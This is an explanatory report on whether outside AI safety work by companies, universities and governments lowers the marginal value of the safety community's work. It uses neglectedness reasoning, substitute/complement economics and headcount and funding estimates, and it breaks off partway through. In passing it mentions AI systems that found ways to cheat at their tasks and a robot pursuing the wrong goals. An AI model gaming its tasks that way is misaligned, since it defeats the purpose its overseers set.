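# When outside attention makes AI safety work less valuable: substitutes and complements in neglectedness reasoning

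## What neglectedness means and why it is applied to AI safety

Neglectedness measures how little money or working time already goes towards solving a problem. People who want to do the most good with a donation or a career use it to choose between causes, because an extra person usually matters more where few people are working. It is one of three factors in a method of comparing problems that developed within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. The other two are the size of the problem and how easy it is to make progress on it.

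In this report, AI safety means work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, and the safety community means the people and organisations that choose their AI work mainly for that purpose. The community's early members relied heavily on the argument from neglectedness, that the stakes looked enormous and hardly anyone was working on the problem. But companies, governments and universities now do a great deal of work under the name of AI safety, and they would do much of it anyway, for profit, for publication or because a law requires it. Whether this outside work makes the community's own work less valuable depends on whether it does the same job.

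### The three ratios

Holden Karnofsky developed the original framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a philanthropic research project that later became Open Philanthropy and is now the funder Coefficient Giving. According to the EA Forum Wiki's *ITN framework*, his three factors were importance, tractability and uncrowdedness, and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute turned them into a formula in late 2014. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, adopted the formula and renamed the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness.

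The quantity everyone is after is marginal value: the good done by one more unit of work, given all the work that others already do. A unit can be a dollar or a year of somebody's time. Nobody can estimate this directly for a problem as large as malaria or AI risk, so 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits it into three ratios, which *Against neglectedness*, a 2017 essay critical of the method, writes out in full:

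- Scale = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Solvability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra unit of resources

Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel, which leaves good done per extra unit of resources.

The third ratio is the easiest to estimate, since it requires only a headcount or a budget. One new person increases a field of 50 by 2% and a field of 5,000 by 0.02%. In general, if R units of resources already go to a problem, one more unit raises the total by a fraction 1/R, so neglectedness is 1/R.

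### Why the next person adds less in a bigger field

The 1/R term alone doesn't show that additional work is less valuable on crowded problems, because solvability might rise as a field grows, which could cancel out the fall in 1/R. Inferring marginal value from a headcount requires an assumption about how progress responds to effort.

The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic. If B is the total benefit and R the resources, then B = k × ln(R) + a constant, where k depends on the problem. Every doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress, whether the field goes from 10 people to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000. The marginal value, or the benefit of one more unit of resources, is the slope of this curve, k/R. As resources grow, solvability stays fixed and marginal value falls in inverse proportion.

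Neglectedness reasoning concerns only how much the next person adds to a field. Suppose each doubling of staff solves another 1% of some problem. In a field of 100 people, the next person to join adds about 0.0144% of a solution. In a field of 1,000, the next person adds about 0.00144%, a tenth as much. The larger field has still solved roughly 3.3% more of the problem in total, because growing from 100 people to 1,000 takes about 3.3 doublings.

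Cotton-Barratt offers a model to explain why returns would be logarithmic. It treats a research field as a collection of separate problems whose difficulty varies enormously, from a week's work to a century's, with no link between how hard a problem is and how much good its solution does. It also assumes that researchers solve the easy problems first. If there are about as many problems at each level of difficulty, then each level takes ten times as much work as the one below it and yields about the same benefit, so total benefit grows logarithmically with the work done.

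The logarithmic rule still roughly holds when researchers don't fully know which problems are easy. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, researchers work on 100 problems at once, each 5% harder than the last, because they can't tell which are easier. After 1,000 units of effort, an extra unit is worth about a quarter of what it was worth after 200, compared with a fifth under the logarithmic rule.

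This is a rule of thumb, which Cotton-Barratt likens to Moore's law. It fits some data. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while spending on finding them grew exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, though other explanations exist. The rule fits worst at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the number of all contributors, and found a logarithmic pattern in mature fields but a square-root pattern in new ones. Under a square-root rule, a tenfold larger field would cut the newcomer's contribution to about a third, rather than the tenth implied by the logarithmic rule. AI safety is a young field, so the square-root rule may suit it better, but the number of first-rate contributors is an unreliable measure of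 progress.

### Two reasons to prefer neglected problems

Diminishing returns are one reason people give for valuing neglectedness. In an essay on the limits of the framework, Donny Feng distinguishes this reason from another that is often given alongside it.

The first reason is that people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours gives the example of mass immunisation of children. It is extremely effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it vigorously, so a new donor will find the best opportunities already funded.

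The other reason is that somebody else may do the work anyway, in which case the newcomer contributes less than it seems. A research finding that nobody makes this year will probably come a few years later, as Cotton-Barratt notes, so an extra researcher usually adds only the value of having it sooner.

One of these reasons can hold without the other. A field may be tiny today but about to receive a lot of money, so the easy problems are still there but others will soon solve them. Or a field may be crowded overall but still contain a job that nobody else will do. A person deciding where to work needs to know which situation they are in, and they can't learn that from a headcount alone.

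In the early days of AI safety there was less need to be careful about this, because both considerations seemed to favour starting early. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued for working on existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival or long-term future) sooner rather than later, partly because extra work brings diminishing returns and partly because more people would work on these risks in future. Someone who joins in 2026 is one of those later people, and so lacks the early start that someone who took this advice in 2015 had.

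According to 80,000 Hours, neglect counts in a problem's favour only if other people neglect it for bad reasons. For instance, few institutes study how to prevent the causes of ageing, but one explanation is that many scientists think the problem is very hard, which is a good reason to stay away. 80,000 Hours thinks risks to the long-term future are neglected for a bad reason, which is that society gives far too little weight to the interests of future generations. The case for AI safety relied heavily on this judgement, because it made the small number of people in the field look like an oversight rather than a reason to stay away.

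### How large the field was, and how large it is now

Early funding for AI safety was small. Sebastian Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, put the 2016 total at about $6.6 million, including significant contributions from the AI labs DeepMind and Google Brain. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending on global health at about $300 billion, some 45,000 times as much. That gap gives AI safety a large advantage over global health in a comparison of causes, before anyone has argued about how likely a catastrophe is.

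80,000 Hours used the full three-factor framework to rank ten causes in 2016. Risks from AI came first and health in developing countries came last, with AI scored as over a thousand times more promising, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. 80,000 Hours warns readers not to take its largest ratios at face value, but the ordering was clear enough. Neglect was still central to its case in 2022. Replying to readers of its profile of the problem that year, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, it called the lack of interest outside effective altruism "a key reason why it seems so useful to work on".

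At that time 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It counted only people working directly on the problem, not those still training for it or its own staff who wrote about it. Its current profile, *Loss of control*, cites a 2025 count of 1,100, with roughly 600 people in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. That count covers organisations that describe their work as AI safety, so it misses, for example, a university researcher who works on the same questions under another name. 80,000 Hours guesses the total is "a few thousand", though not all of them work on the danger of AI systems seeking power. It points out that this is still about the size of one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

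Another approach is to count safety staff at AI companies, as the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, Olson found about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of a combined workforce of more than 11,000. The column doesn't define "safety", which can mean anything from research on controlling future systems to policing how people use today's chatbots.

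OpenAI's numbers show how much the definition matters. The 2025 count lists 25 people there, while Mentat gives roughly 200. Some months of hiring could explain part of the difference, but different definitions of a safety job probably explain more.

Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund, a grantmaking platform, keeps a running list of donors across the field, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The figures in its November edition add up to about $570 million given in 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected in 2026.

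Many of the entries in that last total are estimates, and some money is counted twice because one funder on the list gives to another. Some of the money goes to causes that not everybody would call AI safety. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, listed at $250 million, includes AI's impact on young people in the same programme as the safety of AI models. The list leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which Farquhar's 2016 figure at least partly included. It also leaves out Nvidia's pledge of $250 million worth of computing power over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

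Even so, $1.85 billion is about 280 times the 2016 figure. With logarithmic returns, a dollar given in 2026 would be worth less than half a percent of a dollar given in 2016. That estimate shouldn't be taken literally, because solvability has surely changed too. Researchers in 2016 had nothing like today's AI systems to run experiments on. But it is hard to dispute that an extra dollar is worth less now than it was then, and a newcomer who still argues from 2016 headcounts is using badly outdated numbers.

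Most of this growth, however, reflects the safety community's own expansion rather than outside attention. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big donors had been funding AI safety for a long time, and that the technology's fame had not yet brought in much money from new donors. Most outside work happens in company product teams, university departments and government offices, and the counts above include only part of it.

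80,000 Hours distinguishes direct effort, by people who set out to solve a problem, from indirect effort, by people who help to solve it while pursuing something else. For example, most progress against ageing probably comes from ordinary biomedical research rather than from the few institutes devoted to it. Because indirect effort is so hard to measure, 80,000 Hours usually leaves it out of neglectedness and corrects for it under solvability. Doubling direct effort will solve less of a problem if others have already tried many of the promising approaches.

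Even with this convention, an analyst has to judge how much of the indirect effort bears on the problem, and for AI safety that judgment can change the result greatly. If an analyst starts with the 1,100 people in the 2025 count and adds 9,900 engineers whose job is to make commercial chatbots more accurate, the formula gives the next safety researcher a tenth of the earlier value. That lower figure may be about right if the engineers are solving the problems the researcher would have worked on. Otherwise, the researcher's work is worth as much as it was before the engineers were counted.

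## How to tell a substitute from a complement

Whether those 9,900 chatbot engineers belong in the headcount depends on how their work affects the value of adding another safety researcher. Economists ask a similar question about whether a new machine makes a worker more or less useful, and their test applies here too.

Let V(x, y) be the safety achieved when the community does x units of work and everybody else does y. V_x is the marginal value of community work with y held fixed. The test is how V_x changes as y grows. Mathematicians call this the cross-derivative and write it V_xy. Its sign sorts outside work into three cases:

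- **Substitute** (V_xy below zero): more outside work lowers the marginal value of community work, because it does some of the same job.
- **Complement** (V_xy above zero): more outside work raises the marginal value of community work, because the result needs both.
- **Shared label** (V_xy equal to zero): the two kinds of work have the same name, such as "safety", but neither changes the marginal value of the other.

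Suppose a community researcher is looking for ways to detect when an AI model lies. If a company's engineers are likely to find the same methods, they are a substitute, and the more of them there are, the less the researcher adds. If the researcher can design a test for lying but only a government agency can make companies run it, the agency's staff are a complement, because the test helps only if companies run it. Engineers at a car company who teach vehicles to brake for cyclists may also say they work on AI safety, but they are neither, because they don't affect the value of the researcher's work.

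Outside work can do a great deal of good in all three cases. V_y measures that good and is separate from V_xy, so the braking engineers may save thousands of lives without changing V_x. A negative V_xy means that outside work has made community work less valuable, but community work may still be the best use of a person's career. The test also takes y as given, so it doesn't cover whether others cut back their own work because the community has done some of it.

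*An Axiom for Concavifiable Preferences in View of Alt's Theory* (2021) traces the marginal-value test to Auspitz and Lieben in 1889, Edgeworth in 1897 and Pareto in 1906. Economists have since added rival definitions of the same two words, which Stern (2008) set out to clarify in *Elasticities of Substitution and Complementarity*. Under one of these, two inputs are substitutes if people use more of one when the other's price rises. Stern notes that when there are only two inputs, this price test can never class them as complements. Someone using it would therefore call outside work a substitute for community work almost regardless of the facts, so the marginal-value definition is the one to use for questions about marginal value.

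### The test in numbers

Finding where the line falls between substitutes and complements requires a formula for V. A common choice in economics is the constant-elasticity, or CES, function, which mixes two inputs into a single output. With equal weights it is:

F = (½x^r + ½y^r)^(1/r)

The exponent r, which can be at most 1, sets how well one kind of work can substitute for the other. At r = 1, F is the plain average of x and y, so a unit of one replaces a unit of the other. As r approaches 0, F approaches the geometric mean, √(xy). At r = −1, F is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either input is low. When r is far below zero, F is close to the smaller of x and y, and extra work on the larger one adds almost nothing to F.

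Economists usually describe the same property with the elasticity of substitution, which for this function equals 1/(1 − r). It measures the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs when their relative marginal products change by 1%, with output held constant. It is infinite at r = 1, 1 at r = 0 and 1/2 at r = −1.

If returns are logarithmic, as neglectedness reasoning usually assumes, then V = ln F. The derivation takes three lines:

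- V = (1/r) × ln(½x^r + ½y^r)
- V_x = x^(r−1) ÷ (x^r + y^r)
- V_xy = −r × (xy)^(r−1) ÷ (x^r + y^r)²

Everything after the −r is positive, so V_xy has the sign of −r. Outside work is a substitute when r is above zero and a complement when r is below zero. The boundary, r = 0, corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one. The first formula is undefined there because it would require dividing by zero, but its limit is V = ½ln(x) + ½ln(y). The two kinds of work are in separate terms in this limit, so V_xy is zero.

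Now suppose the community does 100 units of work while outside work grows from 100 units to 900. At the start, F is 100 and the marginal value of community work is 0.005, whatever r is. The table shows the results after outside work has grown.

| r | Elasticity of substitution | F when y = 900 | Marginal value of community work when y = 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 500 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 400 | 0.0025 |
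| 0 | 1 | 300 | 0.005 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 180 | 0.009 |

The same ninefold growth in outside work cuts the value of the next community researcher by four fifths in the top row and nearly doubles it in the bottom one. But F rises most when outside work is a perfect substitute (r = 1), because all of it is useful without more community work to match it. That makes r = 1 the best case for safety, even though the next community researcher is then less valuable.

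In the top row, the next community researcher to join adds a fifth as much as before, but total output per unit of community work rises from 1 to 5, which can make community researchers look five times as productive. Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused* accuses Autor, a labour economist, of a similar mistake. Autor had argued that machines complement construction workers because a worker operating a front-end loader accomplishes far more than one with a shovel. The article objects that this is a fact about average product, and that two inputs are complements only if more of one raises the marginal product of the other.

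More intuitively, outside work lowers the value of community work in this model only if outside work could have achieved something alone. According to Stern, neither input is essential when the elasticity of substitution is above one. At r = 0.5, for example, 900 units of outside work with no community work still give an F of 225, more than double what the two groups achieved together at the start. At r = 0 or below, F is zero without community work.

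Even when outside work complements the community's work, the community's own growth lowers the marginal value of adding more. If x and y both rise from 100 to 900, the marginal value of community work falls to a ninth of its original level in every row of the table. Even at r = −1, if community work triples while outside work grows ninefold, marginal value halves, from 0.005 to 0.0025. Most of the growth in AI safety funding since 2016 has come from the community's own donors, so it has diminishing returns whether outside work is a substitute or a complement.

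### Why the assumed returns matter

The line between substitutes and complements falls at an elasticity of one only because V is the logarithm of F. If V were F itself, r = 0 would give complements, and the marginal value of community work would rise from 0.5 to 1.5 as outside work grew from 100 to 900. Every other value of r below 1 would also give complements, and at r = 1 the marginal value would stay constant.

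A formula in Weinstein (2020), in *Direct Complementarity*, explains why. If V is some function f of F, then:

V_xy = f′ × F_xy + f″ × F_x × F_y

The first term is the interaction between the two inputs inside F, which is positive for any r below 1. The second is the effect of diminishing returns on the total, which is negative whenever f flattens out. Outside work makes the community's contribution more productive, but it also brings the field closer to the point where further contributions matter less. The sign of V_xy depends on which effect is larger.

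Returns between logarithmic and linear can be written as V = F^p, with p between 0 and 1, and V_xy then has the same sign as p − r. The square-root rule, which may describe young fields better than the logarithmic one, has p = 0.5, so the boundary between substitutes and complements moves to r = 0.5, an elasticity of substitution of two. Some outside work that is a substitute under logarithmic returns is therefore a complement under square-root returns. Anyone who thinks AI safety still has plenty of easy problems left has less reason to conclude that outside work has made the community's work less valuable.

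Many economists saw this sensitivity as a reason to abandon the test. Slutsky had spotted the problem by 1915, according to Weinstein's slides. When x and y are goods and V is a shopper's satisfaction, economists can observe only which basket the shopper prefers, so they can relabel the levels of satisfaction to get whichever sign they want. In 1934 Hicks and Allen proposed dropping the test for this reason, and Chambers and Echenique call it misguided to define complements by a closely related property.

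Safety is in a better position because it has a natural unit, the number of percentage points by which work lowers the probability of catastrophe. If V is measured in that unit, the sign of V_xy is a fact about the world, however hard it is to find out. Neglectedness reasoning needs a unit like this anyway, since it compares how much good successive amounts of work do. But nobody knows how fast the returns to AI safety work diminish, so a verdict is weak if it depends on choosing a logarithm over a square root.

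*Ordinal Complementarity* (Almuzara, García-Vázquez and Mullins, 2026) offers a stricter definition that avoids having to choose how to value the output. Two inputs meet this definition only if they are complements under every way of valuing the output that never ranks less output above more. Inputs would meet it if the smaller one sets the result, as when a test for dangerous behaviour needs one researcher to design it and one inspector to run it. Most real pairs are likely to be less clear-cut.

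### When only part of the outside work counts

The CES formula gives the two kinds of work equal weight. In practice a good deal of outside work bears on the community's problem only slightly. A simpler formula captures this with a relevance factor s, the fraction of a unit of community work that one unit of outside work replaces:

V = ln(x + s·y)

The marginal value of community work is then 1/(x + s·y). With x = 100 and y = 900, it is 0.001 if s = 1, about 0.0036 if s = 0.2 and 0.01 if s = 0. The s = 1 value matches the r = 1 row of the table. If s = 0, the two groups' work shares only a label, and the community's work has the same value as if the outsiders didn't exist. The 0.01 differs from the 0.005 at r = 0 in the table only because the CES formula gives community work a weight of a half.

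This formula can't represent complements, since s runs from 0 to 1 and V_xy is never positive. It suits arguments about how much outside work to count, but it will mislead if each side needs the other.

Small values of s matter more as outside work grows. Outside work halves the marginal value of community work when s·y equals x. With nine outside workers for every community researcher, that happens at s = 0.11, and with a hundred, at s = 0.01. Even if 99% of what companies do is irrelevant, the remaining 1% can be as much work as everything the community does if the companies are large enough. The researcher Gavin Leech has offered an estimate of s for AI safety, but such an estimate needs to be very precise when there is this much outside work.

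An average value of s can also mislead. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 20% chance that outside work fully substitutes for community work (s = 1) and an 80% chance that it doesn't substitute for it at all (s = 0). Using the average s of 0.2 gives a marginal value of 0.0036, but the expected marginal value is 0.2 × 0.001 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.0082, more than twice as high. The average hides the fact that community work is worth most if outside work turns out to be useless. Someone who is unsure whether outside work will help therefore has a stronger reason to keep going than someone who is confident that it will help a little.

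### Causes that multiply

Some effective altruists suggested that whole causes could be complements well before companies had large safety teams. In *Multiplicative Factors in Games and Cause Prioritization*, Sam Bankman-Fried (2015) argued that the effects of many of the movement's causes multiply more than they add. If so, it makes sense to support several causes heavily instead of picking the most appealing one.

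Denise Melchin (2018), in *When causes multiply*, extended the idea to causes that are not equally responsive to money. Melchin's illustration is a society that is poor both economically and culturally. If it puts everything into economic growth it may end up as a rich dystopia, and if it puts everything into culture its people will have fine art and die young. A formula for this is:

Human thriving = A × (economic resources)^γ × (cultural resources)^δ

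A stands for everything else that affects the result. The exponents are output elasticities, the percentage by which thriving rises when a resource rises by 1%. The best split of resources is in the ratio γ to δ. If thriving is ten times as responsive to economic spending as to cultural spending, the economy should get ten times as much money, but culture should still get the rest. In real problems the elasticities change as spending changes, so the rule is a guide to what is most lacking only near current spending levels.

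*A formalization of negelectness and it's implications*, a post on the EA Forum, applies the same kind of formula to people and money within a field. In its example, work on malaria nets has 100 units of capital and 10 of labour, while work on carbon emissions has 30 of each. Malaria has almost twice the total resources, so simple neglectedness reasoning favours emissions. But an extra unit of labour adds 158 units of output in malaria and only 50 in emissions, because malaria has a lot of money and few people to use it. An extra unit of capital in malaria adds about 16. A field can have plenty of one input and too little of another, which a single figure for its neglectedness will hide.

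Multiplication corresponds to r = 0, so whether the causes count as complements depends on how value is assumed to grow with the formula's output. If value is the logarithm of the output in Melchin's equation, it becomes γ ln(economic resources) + δ ln(cultural resources), with no interaction between the two causes. The best split of resources is still γ to δ, because taking a logarithm doesn't change which split is best. But spending on one cause no longer makes the next dollar for the other more valuable. Showing that a result needs two things therefore doesn't establish that growth in one raises the marginal value of the other.

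The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Melchin the next day with a different objection, about size. He agreed that multiplication matters when a group controls the quantities involved, such as how a charity divides its budget between hiring and training. But causes usually involve global totals, and a small group can rarely change one of those totals enough for the effect on other causes to matter.

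Shulman's example was a group that reduces the risk of existential catastrophe from 10% to 9%. Saving lives with malaria nets then becomes more valuable, because civilisation is more likely to survive and benefit from the people saved, but Shulman put the increase at a fraction of a percent. Cutting the risk by a percentage point would itself save tens of millions of lives in expectation, even counting only people alive today, so a group that could do it should do more of it. Shulman thought the diminishing returns within each cause mattered far more than any multiplicative effect between causes. Melchin agreed with Shulman's comment, and had already conceded in the post that a small community facing large pools of funding will often end up treating causes as additive.

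Another reader pointed out that if one cause is 100,000 times as responsive as another, a split of 100,000 to 1 is hardly different from giving everything to the first. Melchin replied, in the discussion under *When causes multiply*, that donors should compare the ideal split with what the whole world now spends. If the world already gives the first cause more than its ideal share, the next dollar should go to the second. Neglect still counts in a multiplicative model, but a cause is neglected when it has less than its ideal share, so even a well-funded cause can be neglected.

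Shulman's objection is sound, but it concerns how much a small group can change y, not how the safety community should respond when others change it. The effect on V_x is roughly V_xy times the change in y, so a group that can hardly change y has little effect on V_x, whatever the sign of V_xy. When companies and governments increase y several-fold with their own money, the change is large, and the sign of V_xy matters a great deal.

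The objection does limit how strong one kind of complement can be. Humanity has to survive every major risk, so reducing one makes it slightly more valuable to reduce the others. Suppose outside work halves the risk of catastrophe from people misusing AI, from 20% to 10%. If the risks are independent, work on AI systems that pursue the wrong aims becomes an eighth more valuable, because the chance of avoiding a misuse catastrophe rises from 80% to 90%. That gain is real but small compared with the changes in the table, and it required a very large reduction in misuse risk.

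### One name for two problems

Many mistakes about neglectedness come from measuring importance for a broad problem and neglect for a narrow one, or the reverse. For example, people sometimes say that billions of dollars go into building AI while only a few thousand people work on making it safe. The stakes in that comparison cover everything that might go wrong with AI, but the few thousand are people with a particular set of worries. The count leaves out product engineers, regulators and others who also stop things going wrong.

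In the example of 1,100 safety researchers and 9,900 engineers, suppose the engineers' work does nothing to prevent catastrophe, preventing catastrophe is worth 90 points, and fixing everyday faults in AI products is worth 10. With logarithmic returns and equal solvability, the value of the next safety researcher is proportional to 90/1,100. An analyst who mistakenly uses the importance of the broad problem gets 100/1,100, which is only 11% too high. An analyst who mistakenly uses the broad headcount gets 90/11,000, a tenth of the right answer.

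The size of the first mistake depends on the analyst's values. If catastrophe accounts for only 10 of the 100 points, then using the importance of the broad problem makes safety research look ten times as valuable as it is. Critics who suspect the community of inflating its own case tend to have something like this in mind. The community's own members think that catastrophe is most of what is at stake, so the broad headcount is more likely to mislead them.

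Choosing whom to count amounts to choosing the relevance factor, s, for each person. Counting only people who describe their work as preventing catastrophe sets s to 0 for everyone else, while counting everyone with "safety" in their job title sets s to 1 for all of them. Both methods assign s without examining the work people do.

The mistake is easy to make because the word "safety" correctly describes both problems. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, AI researcher Andrew Critch (2020) defines AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks of any kind, including crashes by self-driving cars. AI existential safety is the special case of preventing risks at least comparable to human extinction in moral significance. The safety community uses "safety" in a sense close to the second definition. Critch thought it was a mistake to treat the terms as near-synonyms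 when deciding what technical work to do, and predicted that the narrow meaning of "AI safety" wouldn't last as the field became more popular. He also thought the broad meaning was worth keeping as a principle around which people with different worries could form alliances.

Critch went on to score ten research areas out of 10 for how much they help existential safety and how neglected they are. The neglect scores compare the technical progress an area has made with the progress it needs, so they don't depend on headcounts. Critch calls all the scores "entirely subjective". Two of the areas show how much a shared name can conceal:

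| Area | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness (keeping systems reliable in conditions they didn't meet in training) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its outputs) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Robustness and interpretability are both called AI safety, and Critch expected both to be much less neglected by 2030. But by these scores, a thousand new people in robustness would give no one a reason to leave interpretability, because they would do little to solve the problem that interpretability helps with. If they joined interpretability instead, researchers there would have reason to reconsider staying, even if the newcomers worked for companies and had never worried about extinction.

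Critch also warned against treating "alignment", which means getting an AI system to do or try to do what a person or institution wants, as a synonym for existential safety. Much alignment research concerns one system and one user, and Critch doubted that this would be enough when many systems and people interact. In a comment on the post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called alignment a direct path to reducing the risk, because powerful systems are less likely to do things that nobody wants if developers can better control what those systems are trying to do. The two agree about what alignment is, so defining the term more precisely wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is about how a catastrophe would come about. An estimate of s has to include a view on that.

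### Three questions about any piece of outside work

Outside work is a substitute for safety work if it produces the same result, even if its name, method and motive are different. For example, a company that studies the inside of its models to fix embarrassing bugs may build the same tool that a safety researcher would have built to look for deception. Its work is then a substitute, even if it cares little about catastrophe. But if the company keeps the tool secret, outside researchers may still have to build their own, and s will be lower than you would expect from the similarity of the work.

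One way to tell whether two kinds of work are substitutes or complements is to imagine taking either one away completely. If what is left still achieves a good part of the result, the two are probably substitutes. If what is left is worthless, they may be complements, and the value of adding to one depends on which is scarce. An agency with hundreds of inspectors and no good tests would gain a lot from one more test designer. A community with dozens of good tests that no company will run would gain very little from another test, and would do better to help find someone to run the ones it has.

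One test is whether the outside work would hold for the systems the community fears. Outside work mostly deals with AI that companies sell now or will sell soon. A method that relies on people checking a model's answers may work very well while people can tell a good answer from a bad one, and fail once they can't. Its relevance factor, s, would then be high for today's systems and close to zero for the ones that could cause a catastrophe. It might still lead to a method that does work on them. Nobody can test this on systems that don't exist yet, so the answer is partly a forecast. Two people can agree about everything a company's engineers do today, yet the first may put s at 0.5 and the second at 0.05. With 100 units of community work and 900 of outside work, the second person will think the next safety researcher is worth almost four times as much as the first person does.

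## The case that outside work substitutes for the safety community's

Early estimates of the size of the AI safety field counted only people who said they were working on it. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), Gavin Leech tried to work out how much those estimates missed. Low counts, such as 80,000 Hours' 2017 figure of fewer than 100 people, had helped convince Leech that AI safety was the best thing to work on. He came to think these counts were too low because many university researchers were making progress on the same problems for other reasons.

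### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

Leech's argument depends on two claims. The first is that some work on capabilities (what AI systems can do) also makes today's systems safer. The second is that some of the work that makes today's systems safer will also help with far more advanced ones. If both are true, part of ordinary AI research is safety research, even if the researchers don't call it that.

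The overlap between capabilities and short-term safety is easiest to see in robustness. If a little noise in an image makes a system misread it, the system is both less safe and less useful, so fixing the fault improves both. The overlap between short-term and long-term safety is more controversial. Leech's clearest example is transparency, which means giving people more direct access to what a system has learned and to its objectives. Transparency was already fashionable in universities, and it was a core part of 6 of the 11 proposals for aligning advanced AI that the researcher Evan Hubinger had recently summarised.

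Leech needs to claim only that at least some work on current systems will carry over to advanced ones. He also offers a weaker version, in which the work can help indirectly. For example, a list of AI systems that had found ways to cheat at their tasks helped him persuade sceptical specialists that a problem existed.

To get a number, Leech estimates SR, the share of AI research that is relevant to long-term safety:

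SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities.
- S is the share that goes into short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety.

Leech estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI. He multiplies that number by SR, the share whose work is relevant, and then applies an 80% discount, so that five of these relevant academics count as much as one researcher working directly on the long-term problem.

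Here is the formula with invented inputs, none of them Leech's. Suppose 90% of AI work goes into capabilities and 5% into short-term safety. Suppose also that 5% of the capabilities work overlaps with short-term safety, and 10% of short-term safety work overlaps with long-term safety. Then:

SR = (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.0045 + 0.005 = 0.0095

In a field of 90,000 academics, 855, or less than 1%, would be doing relevant work. Valued at a fifth of the safety community's rate, they would count as 171 community researchers. That is more than the roughly 110 researchers covered by a review Leech cites of the community's research in 2019. With logarithmic returns, the next community researcher would be worth 110/(110 + 171), or about 39%, of what they would be worth if those 110 were the only people doing relevant work.

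The formula can be written as SR = SL × (C × CS + S), so the result is proportional to SL. If SL is 1% instead of 10%, the estimate falls from 171 academics to 17. If short-term and long-term safety are separate problems, SL is zero and so is the academic contribution. Leech accepts this and says that a percentage discount would then be the wrong way to think about the question.

He also tried to keep the estimate low by leaving out companies and every academic subject except computer science, and by counting the best-known university safety centres as part of the community. He gave academics no credit for influencing policy or training students, although the community was short of senior people who could guide junior ones.

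As a check, Leech looked for academic work that had already helped with alignment. Without searching systematically, he found nine examples, including inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what somebody wants from how they behave. But he thought two pieces of community work from 2019 alone were more significant than the nine, which came from about two decades of academic research. That judgment is hard to reconcile with the idea that academia contributes about as much as the community. Reviewing the post later, Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound", and wished somebody would replace his headcount with any measure of progress on the real problem.

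The trend mattered more to him than the 2020 level. Junior academics seemed much keener on alignment than their seniors, and he thought ordinary academic incentives such as prestige might eventually produce far more alignment work than the community did. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* points out that such growth makes a PhD more attractive, because it is easier to make a career in alignment at a university, but also less attractive, because academic-style safety research will be less neglected.

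### Why companies might do the work anyway

Leech's estimate left out companies because their effort was harder to measure and he didn't need it for a lower bound. As a rough guide to the size of that effort, he noted that companies published about a tenth as many AI papers as universities. The omission now looks large. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a university lab could in theory have made the breakthrough behind GPT, the family of language models OpenAI introduced in 2018, because training one then took only a handful of chips. OpenAI made the breakthrough instead, and Leech came to expect companies to play a bigger part in safety than universities.

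Companies have a commercial reason to solve some alignment problems, because few people will buy a product that pursues the wrong aim. Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, gives the example of a house-cleaning robot. If it is trained only to remove dust, it may throw out dusty valuables or tear open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside. Its makers can't sell it until somebody works out how to give it better goals. According to Leech, Garfinkel found this encouraging because it directs a lot of money to alignment and delays the most capable products until the work is done. Leech worried that weak systems might need only weak alignment.

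One of Leech's readers, who was installing AI models in radiology clinics, described similar pressure. Changing conditions in the clinics made the models unreliable, so the team had to build further models to spot anomalies and to check that each image showed the right body part in the right orientation. The reader thought that every major company deploying machine learning had similar trouble, and concluded that much of the work at Anthropic and at Redwood Research, a safety organisation, was not neglected at all.

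Buck Shlegeris of Redwood objected in 2020 that Leech's 80% discount was too small. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (Shlegeris, 2022), he gave a reason to expect far more outside work in future. He argues that the community's job depends on how gradually AI becomes dangerous. In a slow takeoff, unlike in a fast one, powerful but not yet superhuman systems are in wide use for years before the most dangerous ones arrive.

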